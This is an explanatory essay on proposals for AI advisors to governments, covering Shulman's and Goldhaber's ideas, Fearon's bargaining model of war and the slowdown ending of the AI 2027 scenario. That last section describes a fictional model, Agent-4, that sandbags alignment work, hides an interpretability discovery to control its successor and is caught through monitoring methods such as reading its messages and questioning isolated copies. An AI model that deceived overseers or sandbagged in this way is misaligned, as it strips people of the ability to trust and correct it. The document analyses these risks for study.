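# AI advisors to governments in hopeful scenarios of the transition to advanced AI

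## What an AI advisor to government would do

An AI advisor to government is an AI system that gives a decision-maker forecasts, options or recommendations, while the human keeps the formal power to decide. The decision-maker might be a president, a cabinet, a regulator or a delegation at a treaty conference. Between 2023 and 2026, several researchers wrote essays and scenarios in which such advisors help governments handle the arrival of very capable AI, and the transition goes better as a result. The advisors they describe are far more capable than a chatbot that drafts a minister's briefing notes, and leaders consult them about war, treaties and the pace of AI development.

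The researcher Carl Shulman gave one of the fullest accounts of AI advisors on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2024. He described advisors whose honesty rival parties can each test for themselves, so that a politician who ignores them looks worse to voters. Ben Goldhaber's essay on wise advisors centres on "shared epistemics", his term for common grounds on which different advisors and people can trust one another's reasoning. The best-known scenario is *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025), which has two endings, a race and a slowdown. In the slowdown, leaders turn to AI advice during a contest between the United States and China. Millions of people have read it, including Vice President Vance, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), from the research group Forethought, argues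 that people can build forecasting and negotiating tools sooner than the market would supply them. *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's sequel to *AI 2027*, puts a deal between governments first. Washington and Beijing agree to slow down, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

These accounts share a few terms. An *aligned* system pursues the goals and principles its developers or legitimate overseers intended, and not others of its own. Alignment is hard to establish. *AI 2027* explains that a company can train a model on a document setting out the goals and rules it should follow, but can then say only that the model seems to be following them so far. The *principal* is the person or body on whose behalf an advisor or negotiator acts, and alignment does not determine who that is. Shulman imagines an official who asks ChatGPT how to regulate its maker, OpenAI, and gets a rule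 that suits OpenAI very well. The system might be doing exactly what its developer wanted without serving the official. *Uptake* means whether decision-makers obtain AI advice, understand it and act on it.

An *intelligence explosion* is very fast AI progress after AI systems start doing most of the research that improves AI. *Superintelligence* is AI far better than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. Definitions differ slightly. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which includes a draft treaty, uses the term for AI smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.

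### Four jobs

"AI advice" covers at least four jobs, though writers on the subject often speak of it as one thing. A system could be good at one of these jobs and useless or dangerous at another.

Forecasting means putting probabilities on events, such as a 70 per cent chance that a rival country makes its own advanced chips within three years if an export ban goes ahead. One forecast proves little about the system's accuracy, but anyone who records hundreds of forecasts and their outcomes can check whether events the system rated at 70 per cent happened about 70 per cent of the time.

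A policy recommendation depends on both forecasts and aims. Two honest advisors with identical forecasts may recommend opposite policies because those they advise want different things or will tolerate different risks. Later events can't fully settle whether a recommendation was right, because nobody can observe what would have happened under the policy the government rejected.

Forethought points out that human negotiators often miss the best available deal when time is short, when there are many parties, or when the parties cannot exchange information openly. An AI advisor could help by comparing thousands of possible deals, but it would need to know the worst terms its government would accept, which is the fact a delegation guards most closely. The system remains an advisor only as long as a human approves the final terms and it has no authority to bind its government.

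Verifying agreements means giving each party ways to confirm that the others are complying. A verifying system has to satisfy governments whose interests conflict, so it can't be loyal to any one of them. Forethought suggests AI arms inspectors that both sides could trust not to leak what they see. A human inspector remembers what they saw in a weapons laboratory, but the parties could in principle build an AI inspector that reports only "compliant" or "not compliant", then erase everything else it recorded.

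### Why speed matters

*AI 2027* measures the effect of AI on AI research with a multiplier. At a multiplier of 1.5, a company makes as much algorithmic progress in a week as it would have made in a week and a half without AI help. In the scenario, the multiplier reaches 4 by March 2027, well before AI surpasses people at everything. During a six-month parliamentary inquiry, a company would then make as much algorithmic progress as it would have made in two years without AI help, and the inquiry's findings would describe systems no longer in use.

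Most of the argument for AI advisors starts from this mismatch. Precedent is a poorer guide when conditions change monthly, so forecasts matter more. Staffs have less time to study the options before a leader has to choose. Treaty talks that would once have taken years have to finish in months, and a breach that goes unnoticed for a single season may give the cheating side a lasting lead. Shulman thinks that having two years rather than two months for some of the work of aligning AI safely could make an enormous difference. Forethought adds that a small delay then can change whether a dangerous capability or the protection against it arrives first.

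The same progress would supply the advisors, which complicates the argument. Shulman himself asks how advanced the technology will be when governments face the early decisions, which may well be the important ones. A government without enough time to study its options would also lack time to test an AI that studies them for it. One response is to slow AI development. Axios' *First look* (2026), reporting on *AI 2040*, lists governments' lack of time to grapple with policy among the dangers that a slowdown could reduce, and quotes Larsen, who wants development spread over "many, many years, maybe a decade or so" rather than a single year.

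### What a shared forecast can do

A standard model of war shows what better forecasts could and could not achieve between governments. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight at all. War harms both sides, so there should be some settlement that both would have preferred to fighting. Fearon illustrated this with two parties dividing a sum of money, and the figures below are adapted from his example.

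States A and B dispute a prize worth 100. They can agree to split it, or they can fight, and then the winner takes the whole prize and each side loses 10 in the fighting. A's leaders put their chance of winning at 0.9. War is worth 0.9 × 100 − 10 = 80 to them, so they will accept no less than 80 in a deal. B's leaders put A's chance at only 0.6, which makes their own 0.4. War is worth 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30 to them, so they will concede at most 70, and the two sides cannot agree on a split.

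If both governments accept that A's chance of winning is 0.6, war is worth 50 to A and 30 to B, and any split that gives A between 50 and 70 leaves both better off than fighting. Fearon calls this interval the bargaining range. With the prize scaled to 1, it runs from *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>, where *p* is A's chance of winning and *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub> are each side's costs of fighting. Its width is the sum of those costs, here 20 points out of 100.

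A deal can therefore survive some disagreement. The two estimates in the first case lay 0.3 apart, worth 30 points, and peace would have saved only 20. If an advisor had talked A's leaders down to 0.75 and left B's where they were, A would have demanded 65, and settlements between 65 and 70 would have been open. (The model also assumes that neither side enjoys a gamble and that the prize can be divided. Fearon thinks most disputes are divisible in principle, because states can pay each other or bring in other issues.)

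How much an AI forecaster would help depends on why the leaders disagree. Sometimes analysts have the same facts and reach different conclusions because the world is complicated, and a better forecaster helps directly with that. It is harder for a forecaster to help when the disagreement comes from secrets. Just before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, and most European observers agreed. The Japanese chief of staff thought the odds were even, because Japan knew Russia's weaknesses well and knew what its own reformed army could do. According to Fearon, the Japanese government could not simply announce this because the Russians had no reason to believe it, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made winning less likely. A very good forecaster with only public information might well have made the same mistake as the Russians.

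Governments also gain by bluffing. In Fearon's model, an announcement that requires no sacrifice does not change the other side's demand, because a state would announce whatever got it the best terms. In July 1914 Germany's secretary of state predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and three days later the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. If B's own AI reports that B will fight, A has no more reason to believe it than to believe B's foreign minister, unless A can check how the system arrived at the report. For this reason, Shulman thinks it could be critical that different parties are able to trust that an AI is honest. Forethought hopes for negotiation tools that take in each side's private information and keep it perfectly confidential.

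A shared forecast can also be wrong in a way that benefits one government. Suppose A's true chance of winning a war is 0.9, but both governments accept a forecast of 0.6. A then settles for at most 70, though war would have been worth 80 to A. A government that can bias the shared forecast gains part of the prize without fighting, so each has good reason to suspect the other of trying.

### What a shared forecast leaves unsolved

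Two states that agree on every number could still go to war, because either may break the deal later. Fearon calls this a commitment problem. No higher authority enforces promises between states, and one state may later benefit from breaking its promise.

The same figures can illustrate his model of preventive war. Suppose the prize yields an income of 10 a year, worth 100 in total if each year's delay reduces its value by a tenth, and war costs each side 10. A's chance of winning a war is 0.6 today. Both governments' advisors correctly forecast that it will be 0.9 from next year, because A is about to complete a powerful AI system. From then on, war is worth 0.1 × 100 − 10 = 0 to B, so A can demand the entire income. The most A can offer B today is this year's income of 10. B attacks now because it can expect 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30 from war. A permanent 60–40 split would be better for both,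 giving A 60 instead of 50 and B 40 instead of 30. B rejects it because A cannot commit to honoring it once A is stronger.

In this case the accurate forecast helps cause the war, because B's leaders would have had no reason to strike if they had not seen the change coming. Fearon notes that preventive war happens partly because the states agree about relative power. A first-strike advantage can have a similar effect. If A wins with probability 0.75 when it strikes first and 0.45 when B does, A needs at least 65 to hold back and B will leave A at most 55, so no split is stable. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages are often so large, and thinks they more commonly narrow the range of workable deals and make other disputes harder to settle.

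In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) traced preventive wars, pre-emptive attacks and fights over strategically important territory to one mechanism, a large and rapid shift in the distribution of power. An intelligence explosion in one country would be such a shift. Powell also doubted that better information always favours peace. In his reading of the 1930s, as Britain grew more certain of Hitler's aims, it concluded that it could not accommodate him.

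Verification can help with the part of the problem that forecasts cannot solve. Fearon observes that a rising state may benefit from limiting its own new strength, since doing so may avert an attack. In the example, A could promise not to finish the AI system, but the promise is useful to B only if B can check, while A's chance is still 0.6, whether A is keeping it. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes one such arrangement, in which American and Chinese auditors track where the other country's AI chips are and what they are doing. Inspections must be frequent enough to detect a breach before the shift in power is complete, so an annual inspection would not work against a shift that takes six months. An inspector, human or AI, can only report a breach, and the injured side must still be able and willing to respond.

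### What a hopeful account needs

For AI advice to improve the outcome in the way these writers hope, six conditions have to hold:

1. The advisor is competent at the job in hand. Skill at forecasting elections does not show that a system can draft a treaty or catch a hidden data centre.
2. It is honest, and reports what the evidence supports even when its developer, its user or the system itself would gain from another answer.
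3. Others can check that honesty. A government that cannot tell a truthful advisor from a skilful liar has no more reason to rely on the truthful one.
4. Leaders ask for the advice, early enough to use it, and follow it when it is unwelcome.
5. The advisor serves a legitimate principal. Forethought warns that some coordination tools could help small cliques gain power and keep it at everyone else's expense.
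6. Rivals have advisors they trust too. In the bargaining example A's leaders could know the true odds perfectly well and still end up at war, if B's leaders did not believe them.

Only the fourth condition makes things worse when the others fail. Leaders who have learned to follow an AI advisor use the full power of the state to carry out its mistakes if it is incompetent, or its owner's wishes if it is disloyal. They would lose nothing by ignoring such an advisor.

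## Advisors so widely trusted that leaders cannot easily ignore them

Politicians often face no consequences for ignoring good advice. Carl Shulman thinks trustworthy AI could change that, even if no law required them to listen. In the second part of his interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, he argued that leaders would find it hard to reject unwelcome advice if the public could see it and knew how often such advice had been right.

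### How ignoring advice could become a breach

Many political decisions depend on factual questions that the evidence does not settle, such as what a rival government intends or how a new tax will affect wages. Shulman gives the example of a claim that an unbiased analyst would consider 70 per cent likely to be true. People act as though the claim were certain or false depending on which suits them. A minister can do the same, and if the policy then fails, critics will struggle to show that the minister acted irresponsibly, because nobody had established what a responsible minister would have believed.

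Journalists are held to a firm standard against making things up, but a very loose one against misleading readers with true stories. Shulman cites the blogger Scott Alexander, who argued that the media very rarely lie. Even partisan outlets mostly avoid inventing a source or an interview, because other people can check. But a reporter who wants readers to hate some group can publish one true story after another about its members' misdeeds, even if they behave no worse than anyone else. Readers end up with a false belief about the group, though no single sentence gives an editor grounds to sack the reporter.

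Shulman wants AI to extend the firm standard to matters of judgement. Developers would train a system for predictive accuracy, then use interpretability techniques, which examine the inner workings of a neural network, to find which claims it represents as true. Computer scientists on the left and right would each do this with their own models. If systems built by people who distrust one another keep giving the same answers, a voter with no technical knowledge has a reason to believe them. Shulman compares this with geology, where scientists of every faith agree on plate tectonics and on roughly when the dinosaurs lived, even though their religions have incompatible creation stories.

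A newspaper could then report that one party makes a claim, the other denies it, and truth-tracking AI gives it a 20 per cent chance of being true. Misreporting that figure would be as easy to catch as an arithmetic error. A leader could still go against the advice, but would look much worse to voters if things then went badly. Shulman thinks that even 5 per cent of voters switching sides over this could have an enormous effect.

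The comparison with an invented interview fits forecasts better than decisions. If AI systems estimate the risk of an epidemic at 40 per cent and a president says they estimated 5, anyone can check that the president's claim is false. But a president who accepts the 40 per cent estimate and still keeps the borders open may care more about trade, and a record of accurate forecasts can't prove that choice wrong. Leaders could no longer dispute the odds and would have to defend their aims instead, which would still be a large change.

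### COVID-19, stage by stage

Shulman's main example is how the COVID-19 pandemic might have gone with a public AI advisor, which he calls HonestGPT. He starts years before the first case. The 1918 influenza had killed tens of millions of people, and SARS and MERS had shown that coronaviruses were a likely source of the next pandemic. He puts the damage from COVID-19 at more than $10 trillion and thinks $100 billion a year would have been a reasonable price for prevention. That spending would pay for itself if it lowered the yearly chance of a pandemic that damaging by one percentage point. Most voters can't judge whether a worldwide network of pathogen sensors would achieve this, but they could check whether the advisor's earlier estimates of what public programmes would achieve had been accurate.

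The next stage is early warning. Local officials in Wuhan may have slowed the flow of information to their superiors because they feared a panic would hurt their careers. Shulman imagines that national leaders would have AI systems that read hospital reports and newspapers and forecast the damage an uncontrolled outbreak would do to the country and the party. Local officials would have AI advisors that recommended reporting the cases, and following that advice would give them some protection from blame.

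A public record of accuracy would be especially useful here, because most clusters of unexplained illness never become pandemics. Suppose one in fifty does, and the pandemic costs $10 trillion. The expected loss from each cluster is then $200 billion, so even a very expensive quarantine is worth ordering every time. Yet forty-nine of the fifty officials who order one will look foolish afterwards. Few of their careers would survive if they had relied only on their own judgement, but an official who had followed an AI advisor could point to hundreds of its earlier warnings that gave a 2 per cent chance of disaster, about 2 per cent of which had come true.

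Once COVID-19 was spreading, AI advisors could have told governments which flights to stop and whether their contact tracing was good enough. In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention blocked other laboratories' tests while its own test was faulty and late. Shulman thinks an AI advisor the president trusted could have pushed him to overrule the agency by forecasting how the delay would affect his chances of re-election.

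Shulman's clearest example of politicians avoiding blame at the public's expense is vaccine development. Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that paid for mass production in advance, risked embarrassing its backers if a vaccine failed. He thinks it should have received at least ten times as much money. He also says that European governments that haggled over price lost $10 or $100 for every dollar they saved. If a trusted AI advisor had publicly forecast the value of faster vaccines, spending too little would have been the embarrassing choice. The advisor would also have recommended challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately expose volunteers to the virus, and identified each obstacle to them, including committees that did not meet over a weekend when they could have decided three days earlier.

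Shulman's last stage is public resistance to vaccines. He imagines conservatives hearing from Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company, that refusing vaccination was killing them disproportionately and losing their side votes. They would have found that harder to dismiss than the same message from a system their opponents had built.

Throughout the pandemic, voters could have compared the advisors' dated forecasts with case counts and delivery dates, and rival parties could have asked their own AI systems the same questions. Nobody could have checked forecasts about programmes that governments rejected. Shulman also chose each piece of advice knowing how the pandemic went. A fairer test would score advisors on outbreaks that are still developing.

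### Objections and replies

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Wiblin raised several doubts with Shulman, including that even a very intelligent advisor may be unable to answer some social questions without experiments that nobody can run. Shulman replied that some people already forecast such things better than others, so there is skill to improve on. For example, people who understood the new mRNA vaccines in depth were more likely to expect fast results, while many others relied on how slow past trials had been. This is good evidence that there is room to improve on the average official, but weaker evidence that a machine could go far beyond the best human experts.

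Many people may not believe an AI with a good record, since people often hold beliefs despite good evidence against them. Shulman argues that very few people have to believe it at first. Presidents and party leaders want policies that work, and they can rely on systems that allies have built or audited. AI also provides loyal, expert staff, so a leader who wants a faster vaccine has help finding out what is delaying it.

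Wiblin then objected that politicians might use the advisors to pursue power. An opposition party, for example, might ask how to delay a vaccine until after the election. Shulman accepted that politicians sometimes cause failures on purpose, but said this works only while voters blame the wrong people. He argued that voters would punish the saboteurs if they could ask an advisor which party would leave them better off in four years, and could tell a hurricane's damage from a poor response to it. This reply depends on voters trusting the advisors, whereas his previous one required only that leaders trust them. Private advice might well improve policy under a well-meaning leader, but it would do little to restrain a cynical one.

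### The risk of locking in present beliefs

The same technology could make people much harder to persuade of anything new. Shulman observes that few people want a service that openly offers to lie. Even the Soviet party newspaper was called *Pravda* ("truth"). But people tend to prefer news that flatters their own side when they have a choice.

Someone certain that his religion or politics is true may notice that honest AI tends to weaken people's commitment to it. He might then ask for an assistant that will help him stay good, which seems more respectable than open propaganda. The assistant reasons normally about whether a program will run, but strangely about anything related to the protected belief. Early on, it discourages him from thinking about how he set it up. Cheap AI labour also makes false beliefs easier to defend. Very few scientists will argue that the Earth is a few thousand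 years old, so good propaganda for that view is scarce, but AI could produce a great deal of it.

Governments could do this to whole populations and to their own successors. Shulman describes a ruling party that scores its officials for loyalty and uses AI to raise the scores. If sincere believers score highest, the next leaders will be people the system has turned into sincere believers. Mikhail Gorbachev rose to the top of the Soviet Union even though he thought much about it was terrible, and a regime with such tools might never promote anyone like him. Shulman offers only modest remedies. Researchers can publish how the process works, so that dictators at least do not delude themselves by accident. Companies can refuse to supply the models, but this stops working once very capable models are free to download.

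He expects AI to make public understanding either much better or much worse, and thinks much better is more likely. In the worse case, leaders could consult AI constantly and appear to meet the new standard, while each faction listened to a system it had tuned to agree with its views.

### Goldhaber's wise advisors

Ben Goldhaber, in *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, treats agreement between advisors as a separate requirement. His argument has three premises:

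1. People turn to AI advisors and trust them.
2. The advisors deserve that trust because they have "good epistemics". They consistently use reliable methods to work out what is true, and they avoid deceiving themselves.
3. The advisors have shared epistemics, so people can trust the reasoning of advisors other than their own.

Goldhaber concludes that such advisors would tell the people they serve to avoid an intelligence explosion if and only if it is a real danger, and that humanity could coordinate around the advice. An advisor that warned against every powerful technology, or against none, would meet only half of this standard. Goldhaber opposes an uncontrolled intelligence explosion, but he rejects building advisors to argue for a halt. People would stop trusting the advice once developers had built the answer in beforehand.

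Goldhaber keeps the third premise because he does not assume that real advisors are perfectly rational. A footnote explains why the premise might otherwise seem unnecessary. The economist Robert Aumann proved that if two rational people start from the same probabilities, and each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on, their estimates must match. Good epistemics might therefore lead to shared epistemics automatically.

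In Goldhaber's first scenario, everyone in the world has a trusted AI advisor. Developers have largely solved sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to tell users what they want to hear, and the advisors serve what their users would want on reflection. The advisors point out to many users that they would lose from an uncontrolled intelligence explosion. They also reason that almost everyone else has an equally good advisor and will reach a similar conclusion. People who had kept quiet because they thought they were in a minority discover that most others agree with them. Goldhaber calls this a preference cascade, and he thinks it would carry more weight than any poll or petition and would halt the race to superintelligence.

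Someone with a fatal illness might accept a 5 per cent risk of catastrophe for the chance of a cure, while a healthy person with young children might refuse, even if their forecasts were identical. Even a large majority cannot stop anything until a government acts on its behalf. Goldhaber's cascade is more plausible where nearly everyone stands to lose, as he tentatively suggests by writing "Many (all?) of these users".

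In Goldhaber's second scenario, every government listens to AI advisors. The governments are in a standoff called Mutually Assured Malfunction, in which each country has a reason to sabotage rivals' AI systems before any of them gains a decisive lead. As with nuclear deterrence, they can reach a stable arrangement only if they understand the strategic situation. Advisors would show every government the current situation and the likely result of each move, which reduces the danger of a catastrophic mistake. Each government would also know that its rivals were considering the same advice. Governments with good advice could still break their promises later, as in the bargaining example, so Goldhaber also wants the advisors to recommend hardware and institutions for verifying agreements.

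Goldhaber acknowledges that this could go wrong in several ways. Advice may be too hard to validate, groups may market biased systems as truthful, and people may slowly lose control of decisions as they come to depend on AI. Wise systems may take longer to build than clever ones. In a follow-up essay, *Good AI Epistemics as an Offramp from the Intelligence Explosion*, he adds that AI companies have an incentive to train away any concerns their models have about AI development. An advisor altered in that way could give excellent advice on pandemics and tariffs but useless advice on that subject, which he cares about most.

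### Amodei's hopes for democratic government

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, hoped for smaller improvements in how democracies work. He suggested that AI could make courts more impartial, since it can weigh vague standards such as "cruel and unusual punishment" consistently and researchers can inspect it for hidden bias. He did not want it to replace judges. AI could also help citizens find common ground and claim every public service they are legally entitled to.

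Amodei was much less confident about this than about medicine, and said it might be "unrealistically utopian". He saw no strong reason to think that AI inherently favours peace or democracy, since it is just as useful for propaganda and surveillance. He proposed that a coalition of democracies gain a clear lead in AI and offer to share the benefits with countries that supported it. This fits poorly with Goldhaber's second scenario, because a government on the losing side would have good reason to suspect any advisor the winning side recommends. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei wrote that training AI to follow instructions was still more an art than a science, and that developers had already seen sycophancy and deception in their models.

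### From checkable questions to unprecedented ones

Shulman and Goldhaber hope that people will trust advisors on the largest decisions because of the advisors' record on smaller ones. That inference is fairly safe for a pandemic, since there have been many outbreaks to learn from, but much less safe for an intelligence explosion, which has never happened.

Shulman explained part of the difficulty to 80,000 Hours in describing how to train an AI forecaster. Developers can ask a system what will happen to each of a million workers next year and score the answers. But a recession affects many of those workers at once, and "we have only one history." By a standard formula, *n* forecasts whose errors have an average correlation of *ρ* carry about as much information on average accuracy as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent forecasts. A million forecasts with a correlation of only 0.01 are therefore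 equivalent to about 100 independent ones. For questions about the whole world economy, the correlation is far higher, so the useful record is very short.

A reader commenting on Goldhaber's follow-up essay argues that AI systems need far more data than people do to learn a subject, so they can become superhuman at mathematics and coding, where feedback is plentiful, while they lag in philosophy and long-range strategy. A high overall score could easily hide weakness in the areas where leaders most need help.

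Shulman's best reply is to test the method of reasoning as well as the answers. Developers would write down rules of good inquiry, such as asking whether you would judge the evidence the same way if it favoured the other party, and measure which rules improve accuracy on questions with known answers. The set of rules should be small and simple, so that nobody can hide their preferred conclusions in it. Science gives some reason to think this could work. Shulman says that perhaps half the studies in leading journals replicate. Journals that accept studies based on their plans, before anyone has seen the results, have a much higher replication rate, without their editors needing to know the right answers.

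Developers could also test the rules on history, for example by checking whether a system given only the data available in 1900 could foresee quantum mechanics. Shulman likes such tests but notes that they interfere with one another. Once developers have corrected a system's answers about quantum mechanics, they have given it a strong hint about nuclear weapons, so they can't use nuclear weapons as a fresh test.

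Even flawless reasoning may leave two advisors far apart on an unprecedented question. Suppose one starts with a 1 per cent probability that an intelligence explosion would end in catastrophe, and the other with 20 per cent. Both then see evidence that is three times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it is not. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, the first moves to about 3 per cent and the second to about 43. If the evidence were 10,000 times as likely under one hypothesis, both would end at 99 per cent or above. On everyday questions evidence of that strength eventually arrives, so the two could build up almost identical records and still disagree about the intelligence explosion. Aumann's theorem does not help, because it assumes that they started from the same probabilities. (A deceitful advisor could also build up a good record and lie only when it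 mattered.)

Governments could narrow the gap by breaking the large question into smaller ones that events will soon settle, such as how much faster AI research will go after the next model arrives, or whether that model will try to deceive its testers. A system that answered such questions correctly for two years would deserve more trust about what comes next than one with a good record of predicting elections. But it would still be extrapolating, and a fast intelligence explosion may not leave two years to build that record.

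### Who keeps the record

An advisor's track record persuades people only if they trust whoever keeps it. The record-keeper decides which questions count and when a forecast has come true, and could make a poor advisor look good by asking it mostly easy questions. People are already getting used to trusting AI advice without any agreed record. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, point out that language models often replace traditional search and frequently give personal and highly specialised advice.

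Most voters could not check an advisor for themselves even if they had all its code. Shulman adds that the public often fails to notice when scientists agree, as with vaccines. He therefore wants each faction to have people it trusts among those who create, train or audit the models. *Who Checks the Fact Checkers*, a philosophy paper on trust in AI and experts, similarly favors trusted intermediaries between experts and the public. It warns against relying on free speech alone to defeat misinformation and against asking citizens to learn to spot it all themselves. When discussing how to prevent coups, Shulman mentions that the body overseeing American federal elections has members from both main parties. A public scorekeeper for AI advice could work the same way within a country, but rival states have no shared election commission to copy.

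Goldhaber's follow-up essay describes what could happen if the record-keepers never agree. Some groups listen to cautious models while others race ahead. This turns a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to cooperate as long as the other does, into a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by defecting whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if they cooperated.

The two advisors from the earlier example illustrate the difference. Suppose a joint halt to AI development is worth 60 to each of two governments. Winning the race is worth 100 if it avoids catastrophe and nothing otherwise, and losing is worth nothing. A government that believes the 43 per cent estimate of catastrophe values racing alone at 57, so it will halt if its rival does. A government that believes the 3 per cent estimate values racing alone at 97, so it will race whatever its rival does. If both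 governments believe the higher estimate, they have a stag hunt and can agree to stop. If only one does, it knows its rival will race, so it has to race too.

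## Advice during a race: the slowdown ending of AI 2027

In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese governments both have AI advisors better than any human analyst, but they keep racing and come close to war before they sign a treaty. Two AIs negotiate the treaty, and one of them is deceiving the government it advises.

The story follows two fictional companies, OpenBrain in the United States and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. By the autumn of 2027, OpenBrain relies on a model called Agent-4, which does AI research better than any person. Agent-4 is misaligned. Its goals are to keep doing research and gaining influence, and it plans to design a successor that will serve those goals instead of the company's. OpenBrain's safety researchers have only indirect signs of the misalignment. Adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 makes them better at some alignment tasks, as though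 the noise had disrupted an effort to do them badly. Probes of its neural network also detect thoughts about deception and takeover while it works on unrelated tasks.

### The vote to slow down

In October a whistleblower leaks the researchers' memo to the *New York Times*, and the White House sets up an Oversight Committee of company and government representatives. The worried researchers ask the Committee to stop all use of Agent-4. Their opponents answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is only two months behind. As a compromise, OpenBrain's chief executive suggests keeping Agent-4 at work with extra safety training and closer monitoring. The Committee votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess. In the race ending, which starts from the same point, OpenBrain keeps going.

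The members have no trustworthy AI to consult about this decision. They can't rely on Agent-4's opinion of itself, and Agent-3, the older model that monitors it, is much less intelligent. Public anger and their own fear of a misaligned AI determine what they decide, and all the good AI advice later in the story depends on that decision.

OpenBrain gets better evidence only after the vote. It locks the memory that half a million copies of Agent-4 share, so the copies have to write to each other in English. Weaker models are fast enough to read all the messages, and the researchers use the lies they find to train a lie detector. They also bring in several dozen outside experts. Then they take frozen copies of Agent-4 from different weeks, isolate them, and ask each one the same questions about its earlier research. The copies can't coordinate their answers, and they contradict one another.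 OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down after learning that it had mostly worked out how to read the inside of a neural network and had hidden the discovery so that it could use it to control its successor.

Even Kokotajlo and Lifland treat this outcome as lucky. In a footnote to the scenario, they call it "very plausible" that nobody would catch scheming of this kind.

### From Safer-1 to Safer-4

OpenBrain replaces Agent-4 with a series of four models, starting with Safer-1. Safer-1 reasons in written English, as the models of 2025 did, without Agent-4's memory of numbers that people could not read. The developers don't reward it for thoughts that look good, since that could teach it to write acceptable thoughts while planning something else. Other software rewords its reasoning to disrupt any hidden messages. On large tasks, separate copies of the model make the plan, explain it and carry it out.

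Safer-1 is still misaligned, because its training is much the same as Agent-4's, but anyone reading its reasoning would notice a serious plot. It speeds up AI research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. According to Kokotajlo and Lifland, OpenBrain uses Agent-4 to help train Safer-1, because people working alone could no longer keep up with the research.

The researchers then try one training method after another and read each resulting model's reasoning to see which principles it has adopted. After producing many misaligned models, they find a method that works and use it to train Safer-2. Safer-3 has a more powerful design, closer to Agent-4's, and people can no longer follow its reasoning. Safer-2 can still follow it, so they depend on Safer-2 to check Safer-3. Safer-3 then designs Safer-4, a superintelligence.

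| Model | Date in the story | Ability | How people check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer-1 | Autumn 2027 | Speeds up AI research 20-fold | They read its reasoning and see that it is misaligned |
| Safer-2 | January 2028 | About equal to Agent-4 in October | They read its reasoning and see that it is aligned |
| Safer-3 | February 2028 | Speeds up AI research 200-fold | Safer-2 follows its reasoning for them |
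| Safer-4 | April 2028 | Far beyond the best humans in every field | They review tests and a safety case that AIs mostly wrote |

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use. The safety case for Safer-4 seems sound, and the tests suggest that OpenBrain's methods would catch a scheming model. But if the alignment team has missed something, it can't find out until it is too late. Some people beg for more time, but they aren't given any because DeepCent is close behind.

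Because each model checks the next, one undetected error could spread to all the later models. Suppose an aligned model has a 90 per cent chance of producing an aligned successor that people can't read. Safer-4, two steps on from Safer-2, would then have an 81 per cent chance of being aligned. OpenBrain intends to repeat the step indefinitely, and after ten steps the chance would be about 35 per cent. The plan depends on the odds improving as the checkers become more capable. They might improve, but nobody in the story can measure whether they do.

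DeepCent knows what happened with Agent-4 and suspects that its own model has the same problem. It can't slow down without falling further behind, so it needs a remedy that takes almost no time. China's leaders get their first bad advice about AI from human experts, hundreds of whom claim to have such a remedy. The leaders give in to wishful thinking and order DeepCent to adopt one, and it picks a method that sounds convincing to everyone in the room. Kokotajlo and Lifland explain that alignment research has no settled methods, so it has long been easy to find an expert who will call almost anything safe.

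### Three options for the President

The two governments had already considered a deal in December 2027. OpenBrain had lost its lead by pausing to build Safer-1, but the President had arranged for five other American companies to sell it most of their computing power, which left it with five times as much as DeepCent. China feared that the American lead would become insurmountable and was considering war if it could not get a mutual slowdown. The AIs of the time were fairly confident that each country could monitor the other's chips if both helped design the monitoring hardware and supervised its installation. But neither government was convinced, and neither wanted to appear to give in, so they did nothing.

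By February, the United States has a far better advisor, Safer-3. OpenBrain's chief executive consults it on most of his decisions, and the President asks it about geopolitics. Kokotajlo and Lifland imagine 400,000 copies running at 75 times human thinking speed. The copies keep full reports ready on the 100 questions a user is most likely to ask, and can answer anything else 100 times faster than the best human analysts. Safer-3 is the first model in the series whose reasoning no person can follow.

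When the Americans ask Safer-3 to help chart a path forward, it describes three strategies:

1. The United States could hold back. China would then let its own AIs improve themselves and deploy them throughout its army and economy, and would end up with an overwhelming advantage.
2. It could race. It might eventually become strong enough to defeat China, perhaps without firing a shot. But China might realise what was happening and start a war first, possibly a nuclear one, and it is already making vague threats.
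3. It could make a deal that gives each side most of what it wants, avoids the risk of war and leaves more time to manage the arrival of advanced AI.

Kokotajlo and Lifland give another reason for the deal in a footnote. Safer-3 is not certain that people will keep control of its successors, and it thinks it could reduce this danger if it had more freedom to proceed cautiously.

The President talks to his human advisors and the Oversight Committee, then chooses to race. He reasons that China might not fight, and that if it does, the two sides can probably reach a deal before the war turns nuclear. His slogan is "We win, they lose", which the footnotes trace to the investor Marc Andreessen. DeepCent-1 makes similar arguments in Beijing, and China races too.

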